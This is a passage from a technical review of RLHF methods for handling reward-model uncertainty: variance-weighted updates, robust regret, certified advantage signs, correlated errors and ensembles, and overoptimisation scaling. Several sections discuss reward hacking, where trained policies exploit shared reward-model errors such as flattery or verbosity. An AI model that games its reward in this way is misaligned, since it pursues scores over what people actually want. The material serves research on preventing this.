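The two sides are equal when v is proportional to (r − c)/σ², where c is the average of r weighted by 1/σ². Setting h(y) = σ²(y) achieves this whatever the true rewards are, so the developer needs to know only the noise. The safest small step is therefore proportional to (r̂(y) − m̂)/σ²(y). If the errors are correlated, the same proof gives the distance d⊤Vd, where V is the covariance matrix of the errors.

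### Low risk and high reward

A method can have low risk because it makes only small, safe improvements. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over three answers with true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 2, and their scores have noise SDs of 0.05, 0.05 and 1.5. The risk is 10 per cent for a small KL step and 0.1 per cent for a covariance-weighted step. But the covariance-weighted step mostly moves probability from the worst answer to the slightly better one, and adds little to the best. If the estimates are exact, the largest covariance-weighted step that keeps every probability at zero or above raises true reward by 0.08, while the largest KL step under the same constraint raises it by 1.10.

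Inverse-variance weighting resembles the Bayesian correction only when every score is very noisy. The correction's weight, τ²/(τ² + σ²), is close to τ²/σ² when the noise (σ) is much larger than the real differences (τ). For precise scores, that weight levels off near 1, while 1/σ² keeps growing, reaching 400 when σ is 0.05.

With only two answers, the weighting can't change which one gains probability, because any probability that leaves one answer must go to the other. In the earlier example with scores of 10 and 12, probability still moves toward the noisier answer, which scored 12, even though the answer that scored 10 has the higher corrected estimate.

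### Simulations with known noise

In Banerjee and colleagues' opening example, the reference is uniform over three options and the worst option has the noisiest estimate. Optimising without variance information produces a policy worse than the reference 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent for the variance-aware policy. (They report 1,000 simulated draws, so the second figure can't be a simple count.)

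The next tests used bandits with 50 to 1,000 arms, a uniform reference policy and noise variances that differed by a factor of up to 50. The risk was 16 to 19 per cent for the KL trust region and 5 to 7 per cent for the covariance-weighted one. When every arm had the same noise variance, the two were identical.

The KL trust region did worse when the reference was uneven. With 100 arms, its risk rose from 0.194 under a uniform reference to 0.414 when the reference gave the most likely arm 61 per cent of the probability. The covariance-weighted region's risk stayed at 0.058, because its direction doesn't depend on the reference. According to the risk formula, KL's risk rose because the covariance depends on only a few errors when a few arms hold most of the probability, and those errors are less likely to cancel out. The test assigned each arm's reference probability by its number in the list.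 A real reference policy usually gives better answers more probability, so the result doesn't show that an informative reference is harmful.

The risk formula requires steps too small for any probability to reach zero. Banerjee and colleagues raised the limit well above that threshold in another set of bandits. At 25 times the threshold, the unweighted method's measured risk was still 0.033, close to the predicted 0.035, but at 200 times it was 0.099. The covariance-weighted method's risk also rose, from 0.008 to 0.028, and it was the riskier method in one of 20 problems. A very loose limit can therefore make a harmful update more likely, even though tightening an already small limit doesn't reduce that risk.

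The covariance-weighted method also works less well when the policy is limited in what it can express. In a bandit with eight arms, the method's risk was 0.008 when the policy could change in all seven possible directions, but 0.150 when it could change in only two, barely better than the KL version's 0.158.

### Risk-aware policy optimisation

Banerjee and colleagues apply the idea to language models by changing the reward and leaving the KL penalty in place. Their method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), replaces r̂(y) with (r̂(y) − m̂)/σ²(y). Matching the safest step exactly would also require dividing by the answer's reference probability. RAPO leaves out this division because that probability typically varied by a factor of about e^56 among 16 answers to one prompt, so the least likely answer would dominate the update.

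The variances come from an ensemble of reward models. In one ensemble of ten, the median variance of the scores for the preferred answer ranged from 3.8 to 5.1 across four datasets, on a scale from 1 to 20. The models disagreed much more about some answers than others. RAPO uses only these individual variances, so it treats the covariance matrix as diagonal and ignores any error that several answers share.

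Banerjee and colleagues measured how much omitting the division increased risk on 512 prompts with 16 candidate answers each, where they could compute every update exactly. With a uniform reference, RAPO and the safest update both had a risk of 0.235, failing almost a quarter of the time, compared with 0.292 for ordinary rewards under KL. When the most likely candidate had 20 times the reference probability of the least likely, the risks were 0.234 for the safest update, 0.273 for RAPO and 0.318 for ordinary rewards.

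They also trained two language models with PPO. Each run used one member of a 20-member ensemble as the reward and estimated the variance from the other 19. The variance penalty subtracts 0.1 times the variance from the reward. The table shows how often the policy's gold reward was no higher than the reference's at the last checkpoint within each KL radius.

| Model and objective | KL 0.5 | KL 1 | KL 2 | KL 4 | KL 8 |
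|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 0.155 | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.267 | 0.378 |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.203 | 0.263 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.187 | 0.215 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 0.277 | 0.363 | 0.472 | 0.553 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 0.267 | 0.338 | 0.462 | 0.535 | 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.047 |

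RAPO's advantage is large on Qwen, but on Pythia it appears mainly at the wider radii. For ordinary PPO, a tighter radius lowered the risk, which the small-step theorem doesn't predict. The theorem doesn't apply here because an answer of a few hundred tokens has such a tiny reference probability that no usable step is small enough. RAPO's results therefore support a method inspired by the theorem, but they don't test the theorem itself.

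The table counts how often a policy improved on the reference, not by how much, so it can't show which objective gives the highest average reward. The gold reward model was AlpacaFarm's model of human preferences, and any mistake it shares with the training rewards would go unnoticed. The number of Qwen runs behind the table is also unclear, because Banerjee and colleagues give 20 samples at most radii in their text but 60 to 69 in their table of sample counts. Many samples also reuse the same ensemble member with a different KL target.

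### Subtracting a variance penalty

A more common way to use uncertainty is to subtract a variance penalty from the estimated reward and optimise r̂(y) − λσ²(y), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the PPO runs, the risk with this method differed from that of ordinary PPO by at most 0.025. In the bandits, the method with λ = 0.1 performed about the same as the KL trust region with no variance penalty, and with λ = 1 the risk was 0.20 to 0.33.

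The covariance identity explains why the penalty does so little. For a small KL step, the gain in true reward now has the sign of

Var(r) + Cov(r, ε) − λ · Cov(r, σ²).

The random term, Cov(r, ε), is the same as before, because the penalty doesn't reduce the weight of any noisy score. The last term raises the gain only if worse answers tend to have noisier scores. The bandit problems weren't designed to relate noise to quality, so the penalty helped in some and hurt in others. A variance penalty makes more sense when optimisation leads to unfamiliar answers that are worse and harder to score. Dividing by the variance reduces the weight of noisy scores even if noise and quality are unrelated.

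### Risk rules from econometrics

Econometric rules for choosing policies from estimated effects differ in how they treat risk. In the example with true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 2, Moon's risk-neutral planner would choose the third answer if that answer had the highest corrected estimate. More cautious rules maximise a lower confidence bound on welfare, which is the estimated gain minus k standard errors.

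For a small step away from the reference, this bound is

Σ r̂(y) · d(y) − k · √(Σ d(y)² · σ²(y)).

Doubling the step doubles both terms, so the rule either keeps the reference or moves as far as the limit allows. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument, with r̂ in place of r, shows that the best direction is again (r̂ − m̂)/σ². The rule moves only if ẑ = √(Σ (r̂ − m̂)²/σ²) exceeds k. It therefore uses the same direction as Banerjee and colleagues, but keeps the reference when the evidence is weak.

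This safeguard needs a large k when there are many answers, because choosing the best direction inflates ẑ. With 100 equally good answers, noise alone makes ẑ about 10. A chooser who used k = 1.64, the usual value for a one-sided 5 per cent test of a single fixed policy, would almost always move away from the reference policy.

### Robust regret

Econometrics and operations research also use minimax regret, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy available. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply this criterion to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They allow for any distribution of users' rewards within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. Wasserstein distance measures how far a distribution must be shifted to turn it into another. Because a policy's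 expected reward depends only on average rewards, the condition simplifies, in the version used for training, to a limit δ on the sum of the absolute errors over all answers to a prompt.

The worst case uses the entire budget to raise the reward of one answer y. Always giving y would then earn r̂(y) + δ, while the chosen policy gains only δ · π(y). Its largest possible regret is therefore

max over y of [r̂(y) + δ · (1 − π(y))] − E[r̂].

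The policy that minimises this gives each answer below the top-scoring one a probability of (r̂(y) − t)/δ if its score r̂(y) exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring answer gets the remaining probability. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more answers receive some probability.

For the three summaries, the policy always gives C if δ is 1 or less. At δ = 2, it gives B with probability 0.25 and has a true reward of 0.625. Its highest true reward at any δ is 0.67. The formula doesn't include the reference policy, so a very large δ pushes the policy toward uniform. A uniform policy over all possible strings would produce gibberish, but the training algorithm compares only answers sampled from the current policy.

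Wang and colleagues contrast this with maximising worst-case reward, which at δ = 2 splits the probability equally between B and C. They prove that if the scores rank all answers correctly, the regret method has at least as high a true reward at the same δ. But hedging is unnecessary when the ranking is correct, so the theorem shows only that the regret method loses no more reward by hedging than the worst-case method does. In the example, the ranking is wrong and the worst-case method does better, with a true reward of 0.75.

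They argue that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference, can be useful but limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. They add that the penalty blocks some real improvements and leaves open what the objective should be. Their own algorithm has no KL penalty and instead adds a bonus to the reward, which is largest for high-scoring answers that the policy is unlikely to give. However, the bonus contains no information about which scores are wrong, so it doesn't repair the reward either. In their best version, δ also increases with the policy's KL divergence from the reference, so KL still serves as a measure of uncertainty.

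In their experiments on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version reached a peak gold reward 1.43 above the initial policy's, averaged over five seeds. The peak was 1.27 for GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, 1.20 for PPO, 1.00 for an ensemble with a variance penalty, and 0.79 for worst-case reward. A simpler version of the regret method, which gave the whole bonus to one sampled answer, reached 1.17. The training losses had no explicit KL penalty, so these results don't show that robust regret beats a well-tuned KL penalty. Finding each peak also requires the gold reward model, which Wang and colleagues used to tune their method.

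### Certifying the sign of an update

Policy-gradient training often samples a group of answers to a prompt and computes each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, an algorithm that checks how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse the advantage's sign.

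The last layer of a reward model usually computes r̂ = w · f + b, where f is a vector of features of the answer and w is a vector of weights. Let f̄ be the group's average feature vector, so that answer j's advantage is A_j = w · (f_j − f̄). If w changes by a vector of length s, the advantage changes by at most s · |f_j − f̄|. The sign can't reverse as long as s is smaller than

Δ_j = |A_j| / |f_j − f̄|,

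which Ono and colleagues call the certified sign-preservation radius.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − s/Δ_j, which gives its worst-case value. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 1, but one is at a feature distance of 2 from the average and the other at 10, so their radii Δ_j are 0.5 and 0.1. With s = 0.2, their advantages become 0.6 and −1. The algorithm therefore lowers the probability of the second answer, even though that answer scored above average.

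The algorithm therefore suppresses updates whose advantage is small relative to how unusual the answer's features are, and reverses those with a radius below s. It sets s for each batch so that a chosen share of the answers has a smaller radius. Ono and colleagues expect this to catch verbose or formulaic answers that score well through spurious features. The rule is symmetric, so it also raises the probability of a low-scoring answer if its radius is small enough. This protects against sign errors in both directions, which simple caution about unusual answers would not do.

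The table shows win rates against human-written answers, as judged by a gold model. TL;DR is a summarisation task, and AlpacaFarm contains general instructions. Dr.GRPO is the policy-gradient method that SignCert-PO modifies. BSPO discourages answers unlike the reward model's training data, and AdvPO optimises against a pessimistic reward.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Variance penalty | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
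|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

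SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six rows, but in three of those it leads the best alternative by only about 3 points or less. On TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it is slightly worse than Dr.GRPO and well behind BSPO. Several baseline results come from a single training run, and Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. SignCert-PO gains most with the smallest Pythia model, and on that model it helped most when the reward model was trained on little preference data. It adds almost no training time and, unlike RAPO, needs no ensemble.

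### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that the uncertainty estimate can be wrong for exactly the answers that optimisation favours. Even sampling noise in the estimate can do harm. In one set of Banerjee and colleagues' bandits, the covariance-weighted method had a risk of 0.008 with the exact variances and 0.023 with estimates from five ensemble members. With three members the risk was 0.052, higher than the 0.034 from ignoring uncertainty. In a PPO test on Qwen, RAPO with five members still had a much lower risk than ordinary PPO, so it doesn't always need a large ensemble.

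A larger ensemble doesn't help if its members make the same mistake. RAPO's PPO runs use an ensemble whose members share every layer except the last, so they are more likely to make the same mistake than separately trained models. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work that found ensemble penalties fail when all members reward the same spurious feature. Dividing by the variance, as RAPO does, then makes the problem worse, because the variance is low when the members agree. Suppose an exploit scores 2 points above the average with a variance of 0.1, while a good answer scores 1 point above with a variance of 1. The exploit's lead over the average is twice the good answer's before the division and 20 times after it.

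SignCert-PO has a similar weakness. Since A_j = w · (f_j − f̄), the radius Δ_j equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and f_j − f̄. It is largest when an answer differs from the others in the direction that the reward model rewards. If that direction includes a spurious feature, such as length or flattery, the answers that exploit it most directly can get the strongest certificates. A certificate means that the sign would survive a small change in the last layer, but the sign may still be wrong. In tests on Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues found that answers with larger radii more often had the same sign under the gold model, so the radius carries some information about real errors.

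A KL penalty doesn't depend on an uncertainty estimate, which is a reason to keep one alongside these methods, as RAPO and SignCert-PO do. But dividing by small variances can widen the range of the scores, R, which raises the exp(R/β) cap on harm for a given β. Banerjee and colleagues reduce this problem by setting a minimum variance and rescaling the scores to match the overall size of the originals.

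## How correlated errors change the benefit

Most of the calculations so far assume that reward errors on different answers are independent. Real errors can be correlated in four ways. A reward model can make similar errors on several answers to one prompt, or on similar answers to different prompts. Its errors can depend on how good the answers really are. And several reward models can make the same error on the same answer. Correlation can make noisy scores much safer or much more dangerous to optimise, depending on the pattern.

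### A common offset cancels

Suppose a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount b. The same answer still scores highest, so the estimated-optimal policy and best-of-N don't change. The tilted policy doesn't change either, because the factor exp(b/β) cancels at every β. The developer will still overestimate how good the answers are.

Errors that are only partly shared behave in a similar way. Suppose every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. If ρ isn't negative, each error can be written as

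ε(y) = σ · (√ρ · g + √(1 − ρ) · u(y)),

where g is the same for all answers, u(y) is independent for each answer, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The term with g is a common offset and cancels. The noise that affects the choice has a variance of only (1 − ρ)σ².

With independent noise, Smith and Winkler's three worthless options had an average disappointment of 0.85. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the average disappointment falls to 0.85 · √(1 − ρ), which is 0.60 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.27 at ρ = 0.9. Correlation also improves the choice. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best option has the highest estimate 92 per cent of the time at ρ = 0.75, compared with 73 per cent under independence.

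When errors are positively correlated, a pull toward the uniform policy protects against less error and gives up more expected reward. In the earlier example, with raw estimates of 12, 10 and 5 and an SD of 3 for both the prior and the noise, the Bayesian correction halved the differences between answers, so a uniform choice gave up 1.5 points of expected true reward. At ρ = 0.75, the right weight on the differences is 9/(9 + 2.25), or 0.8, and a uniform choice gives up 2.4 points.

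### Bounds on the winner's bias

The factor √(1 − ρ) also appears without the assumption of normal errors. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, study how far, on average, the highest of M estimates exceeds the true value of the best option. This bias is at most E[max ε], the average of the largest error.

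Their proof starts from the fact that none of M numbers can exceed their mean by more than √((M − 1)/M) times the square root of the sum of their squared deviations. Apply this to the M errors. Their mean ε̄ averages zero, the sum of squared deviations is Σε² − M · ε̄², and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. So

E[max ε] ≤ √((M − 1)/M) · √(V − M · E[ε̄²]),

where V is the total variance of the errors. With equal variances and equal correlation, the right-hand side becomes σ · (M − 1)/√M · √(1 − ρ). For three options with σ = 1 this is 1.15 · √(1 − ρ), compared with the actual 0.85 · √(1 − ρ) for normal errors.

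The table gives upper bounds on the average largest error when each error has an SD of 1. The last row gives the exact value for normal errors.

| What the chooser knows about the errors | Three options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their dependence | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| No two are negatively correlated | 1.15 | 2.85 |
| They are independent | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| They are independent and identically distributed | 0.89 | 2.06 |
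| They are independent and normal | 0.85 | 1.54 |

The bounds in the second and third rows are new, while the others date from the twentieth century. The worst case in the second row has errors that are uncorrelated but still dependent, so the row does not show that positive correlation is worse than independence. If every pair of errors is positively correlated, the bias stays below that bound. The worst case for independent errors has one option with no noise, so the bound of 1.00 is slightly too high for options with equal noise.

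Viakhirev and colleagues also measured covariances in nine real selection pools. Four pools each contained eight ways of prompting and sampling from one 7-billion-parameter language model, with a different benchmark for each pool. The other five each contained 16 small classifiers. The noise came from the evaluator's random draw of test questions. In eight pools, every pair of candidates had positively correlated scores, presumably because a question that is hard for one candidate is usually hard for the others. The ninth, a pool of classifiers for types of wine, contained a negatively correlated pair.

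Scoring all candidates on the same questions takes advantage of this correlation. With a budget of 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Viakhirev and colleagues either gave all eight configurations the same 64 questions or gave each one its own eight. The winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with shared questions and 18.9 with separate ones. Using an eighth as many questions per configuration multiplies the noise by √8, or about 2.8. The average largest error grew by a factor of 4.7, and most of the remaining increase occurs because the errors no longer share a common offset.

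A smaller bias did not always mean a better choice. In six of the nine pools, using separate questions gave a winner whose true accuracy was slightly closer to the best. Ties may explain this, since the candidates in most of those pools answer at least about 90 per cent of the questions correctly and often get all eight right.

### Errors shared by a group of answers

An error shared by only some of the answers doesn't cancel. Suppose a prompt has 100 short answers and 100 long ones, all equally likely under the reference policy, and every reward error has a standard deviation of 1. Optimisation moves a probability of 0.5 from the short answers to the long ones, so the policy now gives only long answers. The error in the estimated gain is Σ d(y) · ε(y), where ε(y) is the reward error for an answer and d(y) is the change in its probability, which is +0.005 for each long answer and −0.005 for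 each short one.

If the errors are independent, this sum has a variance of 200 · 0.005² = 0.005 and an SD of 0.07. If all the long answers share one error and all the short answers share another, the variance is 2 · 0.5² = 0.5 and the SD is 0.71. If the long answers score 1 point higher on average than the short ones, the estimated gain is 0.5, which is seven SDs from zero when the errors are independent and less than one when they are shared.

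Even a weak correlation has a large effect. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the SD is 0.23, and increasing each group to 10,000 answers lowers it only to 0.22.

A reward model that overrates length or flattery makes this kind of error. Spreading probability more evenly over the flattering answers doesn't help, because all of them have the error. If half the reference policy's probability is on flattering answers, doubling the probability of each and dropping the rest gives a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, about the same as best-of-4. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 would also allow this shift. A stronger pull towards the reference policy moves less probability to the flattering answers, which reduces the estimated gain and its error in the same proportion.

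A trust region weighted by the full covariance matrix would treat the move as risky. But Banerjee and colleagues' RAPO uses only the individual variances, which would give an SD of 0.07 in this example.

The same problem arises across prompts. If each prompt has its own independent pair of group errors, the error in the average gain over 10,000 prompts has an SD of only 0.007. If the reward model overrates length equally on every prompt, the SD is still 0.71, and more prompts don't reduce it. If the errors on different prompts have a correlation of just 0.1, the SD is 0.22. Training is likely to find such errors, because a language model can learn a single habit, such as writing longer answers, and apply it to every prompt.

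Offsets that differ between prompts don't harm the policy, but they can mislead anyone evaluating the reward model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The correlation between a judge's scores and the labels over all answers made the judge look much better at choosing among four answers to the same prompt than it was. Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice among answers to a single prompt.

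### Correlations in a ten-model ensemble

Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble of ten reward models gives a rough measure of how much of a reward model's noise cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. They trained the models on the same data with the same settings, then scored pairs of accepted and rejected answers from the four parts of RewardBench, a test set for reward models. For each pair, they computed the variance of the accepted answer's score across the ten models, and the variance of the difference between the two answers' scores.

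If both scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². The last two columns of the table use this formula. Their values are approximate because the accepted and rejected answers' scores may not have equal variance, and because the inputs are averages over many pairs.

| Dataset | Mean variance of one score | Mean variance of the difference | Implied correlation | Noise SD per answer without the offset |
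|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

Single scores are about equally noisy on chat and reasoning prompts, with an SD slightly above 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, however, nearly all of that noise shifts both answers' scores by the same amount, so it can't affect the choice between them.

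Removing the offset matters for methods that weight scores by their inverse variance. Suppose the offset has a variance of 4, and the scores of two answers have additional independent errors with variances of 0.1 and 1. Their weights should differ by a factor of ten. If the developer doesn't remove the offset, the variances are 4.1 and 5, and the weights differ by a factor of only 1.2.

The reasoning scores could be wrong even though the figure for reasoning is low. If all ten models learned from the same comparisons to overrate confident answers by 2 points, that error would not raise any number in the table.

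### What averaging reward models removes

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much an ensemble can help. Let κ be the correlation between two models' errors on the same answer, and σ² the variance of each model's error. Errors here exclude each model's average error on the prompt, since that is an offset. For J models, the average error has variance

σ² · (κ + (1 − κ)/J),

while the expected disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of a model's score from the ensemble's mean, is

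σ² · (1 − κ) · (J − 1)/J,

provided the models have the same offset on the prompt. Averaging removes the part of the error that differs between models and leaves the shared part, so the variance never falls below κσ². Disagreement measures only the part that averaging removes. An ensemble can therefore disagree widely and still have a reliable average, or agree closely and be wrong.

An ensemble of J models whose errors have pairwise correlation κ does as well as J/(1 + (J − 1)κ) independent models. In an audit with four judges, Afrin and Shihab estimate this number at about 1.5. With equal variances, that implies a κ of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would do only as well as about 1.8 independent ones.

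In best-of-N, if the judges' average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the chosen answer's error averages at most √(2v · log N), excluding the offset. For N = 16, σ = 1 and κ = 0.56, this bound is 2.35 for one judge, 1.92 for four and 1.76 for an unlimited number.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more favourable result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As a developer averages more reward models, the true reward of the resulting tilted policy approaches what optimising the true reward directly would achieve, with a gap of order 1/√n for n models. They call their assumptions mild, but Afrin and Shihab's formula shows that these assumptions must rule out any shared error that varies between answers, which is a strong requirement for models trained on the same preferences.

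As with a single reward model, the scores alone don't show whether they reflect real quality or a shared error. If every judge gives summary C a score of 2, only comparison with an outside standard can show whether C is worth 2 or every judge overrates it by 1.5.

Noise in the outside standard also enters every judge's estimated error, so it looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a held-out model, so their figure of 1.5 could be too low. It could also be too high if the held-out model shares some of the judges' mistakes. Two standards with independent errors would solve the noise problem, but the two held-out models that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, where answers are checkable, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

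On GSM8K they also tested every subset of a group of five judges, using each subset to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. The average of all five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the test prompts, about 3 percentage points more than single judges did. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37 per cent of the prompts. No other way of combining the scores, including weights based on the judges' covariances, was clearly better than the plain average.

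Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models share errors. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each of three tasks. For a given size and task, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected by best-of-N. Models from other pretraining runs scored those answers well below the selecting model's own score, while models from the same run scored them closer to it. Two models from different runs chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

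Reward models that share pretraining share errors, and ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from one run, which in turn did better than a single model. But some errors were common to all the runs. Summarisers wrote too little when trained for factual accuracy and too much when trained for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers, because every model in the ensemble gave these outputs high scores.

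Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and the constant can differ between models. These differences don't change the ranking by the ensemble's mean, but they can make the minimum or median meaningless. If one model's constant is 5 points lower than the others', the minimum is nearly always that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

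*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models used as judges. Training against several judges gave a smoother reward curve than training against one, but with longer training the ensemble's score kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as it had with a single judge.

### Errors that depend on true reward

A small step toward higher scores raises true reward when Var(r) + Cov(r, ε) is positive, so errors that favour worse answers can reverse the benefit even if they are small and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this happens in practice. They found light-tailed scores in open reward models, and their theorem rules out overoptimisation when light-tailed errors are independent of true reward, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed overoptimisation in 2023. Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies optimised for high error activate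 features in the reward model that people dislike. They also say that the reward models in the 2023 experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

This dependence may be barely visible at first, as an invented example shows. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the reference's answers have perfectly accurate scores, with true rewards that are normal with mean 0 and SD 1. The other 0.1 per cent are flattering answers with a true reward of 0 and a score of 5. Scores and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99 under the reference policy. As β decreases, true reward rises to about 1.0 near β = 0.8, then falls to 0.08 at β = 0.33, where 97 per cent of the policy's answers are flattering. Without the flattering answers, true reward at β = 0.33 would be 3.0. A moderate pull towards the reference is valuable here, unlike in the calculation with independent Gaussian errors. A developer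 who knew about the flattering answers could do better still by correcting a score of 5 to about 0.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a way to look for such dependence before training. They use the exact form of the covariance identity, which involves only the reference policy. Given a sample of reference answers with both scores and trusted rewards, the predicted true reward at any β is

Σ r(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Σ exp(r̂(y)/β),

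where the sums run over the sample. The prediction becomes unreliable as β falls, because a few high-scoring answers then dominate both sums. In the earlier Gaussian calculation at 8 nats, about 8.9 million reference answers would carry as much information as one answer from the tilted policy. And in the example with flattery, a sample of 500 reference answers would contain no flattering answer 61 per cent of the time.

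### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The effect of an error also depends on how likely the policy already is to give the answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on policy-gradient training. They analyse a single prompt with a finite set of answers and exact gradients. In the simplest version, where answers share no features, the logit of an answer (its log-probability up to a constant common to all answers) changes at the rate

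π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂),

with the average taken under the current policy.

The factor π(y) makes gradient training different from the tilted policy. The tilt multiplies an answer's probability by an amount that depends only on its score. Gradient training hardly changes a rare answer's probability at first, even if its score is very high.

Two kinds of error are harmless for this reason. If an answer's wrong score is below the policy's initial average, the answer generally doesn't gain probability, so the error rarely matters unless the answer is one of the best. And if the initial policy almost never gives the misrated answers, training on the wrong scores produces nearly the same policy as training on the right ones. The theorem behind the second claim covers very little training, though. With typical values for its other constants, it guarantees that the two policies stay within 0.01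 of each other only if the misrated answers have a total probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and one in 24 billion for two. Errors on rare answers may therefore become harmful as training continues.

Helpful errors underrate mediocre answers that the policy already gives often. Suppose the initial policy gives a bad answer with probability 0.6, a mediocre one with 0.39 and the best one with 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Under correct scores, the mediocre answer's logit initially grows 14 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy moves toward the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the best answer is the only one whose logit grows.

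This benefit arises because gradient training can get stuck before it reaches the best policy, and a wrong score can help only by preventing that. Among all policies at a given KL divergence from the reference, the tilted policy for the true reward has the highest true reward, so no error in the scores can improve on it.

The same mechanism produces a harmful error. If a reward model overrates a poor but common answer, training can stall at that answer even when the best answer still has the highest score. This error is easy to miss because the run shows only slow progress, with no high-scoring exploit to find.

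Shang and colleagues used the classification to build accuracy measures for reward models that weight each misranked pair by how much harm it is likely to do in training. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. They also found that giving credit for partly correct answers can slow training when the initial policy is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

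## What training runs show

A penalty would only limit true reward if reward errors were like independent Gaussian noise, but a moderate one would help a great deal if they were like the rare flattering answers in the last section. Training runs can show which case is closer to reality, but comparing final models isn't enough. A run without a penalty may pass through a very good policy before reaching a bad one, while a penalised run stops near the good one. In that case, a developer could do just as well without the penalty by saving the earlier version of the unpenalised model.

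### Better policies or an earlier stop

Two comparisons distinguish these possibilities. The first plots true reward against KL divergence from the reference for both runs, to see whether the penalised run has a higher true reward at the same divergence. If the curves coincide, the penalty only determines where on the curve the penalised run ends. The second compares the highest true reward that each run reaches.

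Stopping in the right place is still useful, because developers usually can't observe true reward during training. But choosing β, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where true reward peaks. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and suppose that estimated reward grows as s · d. The penalised objective, s · d − β · d², is highest at d = s/(2β). With s = 1, a β of 0.1 stops the run at 25 nats and a β of 0.2 stops it at 6.25. If true reward peaks at 25 nats, the larger penalty loses part of the gain, and developers can't detect that loss from the estimated rewards.

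### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that many later studies copy. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these reward models and measured the gold reward throughout.

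Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

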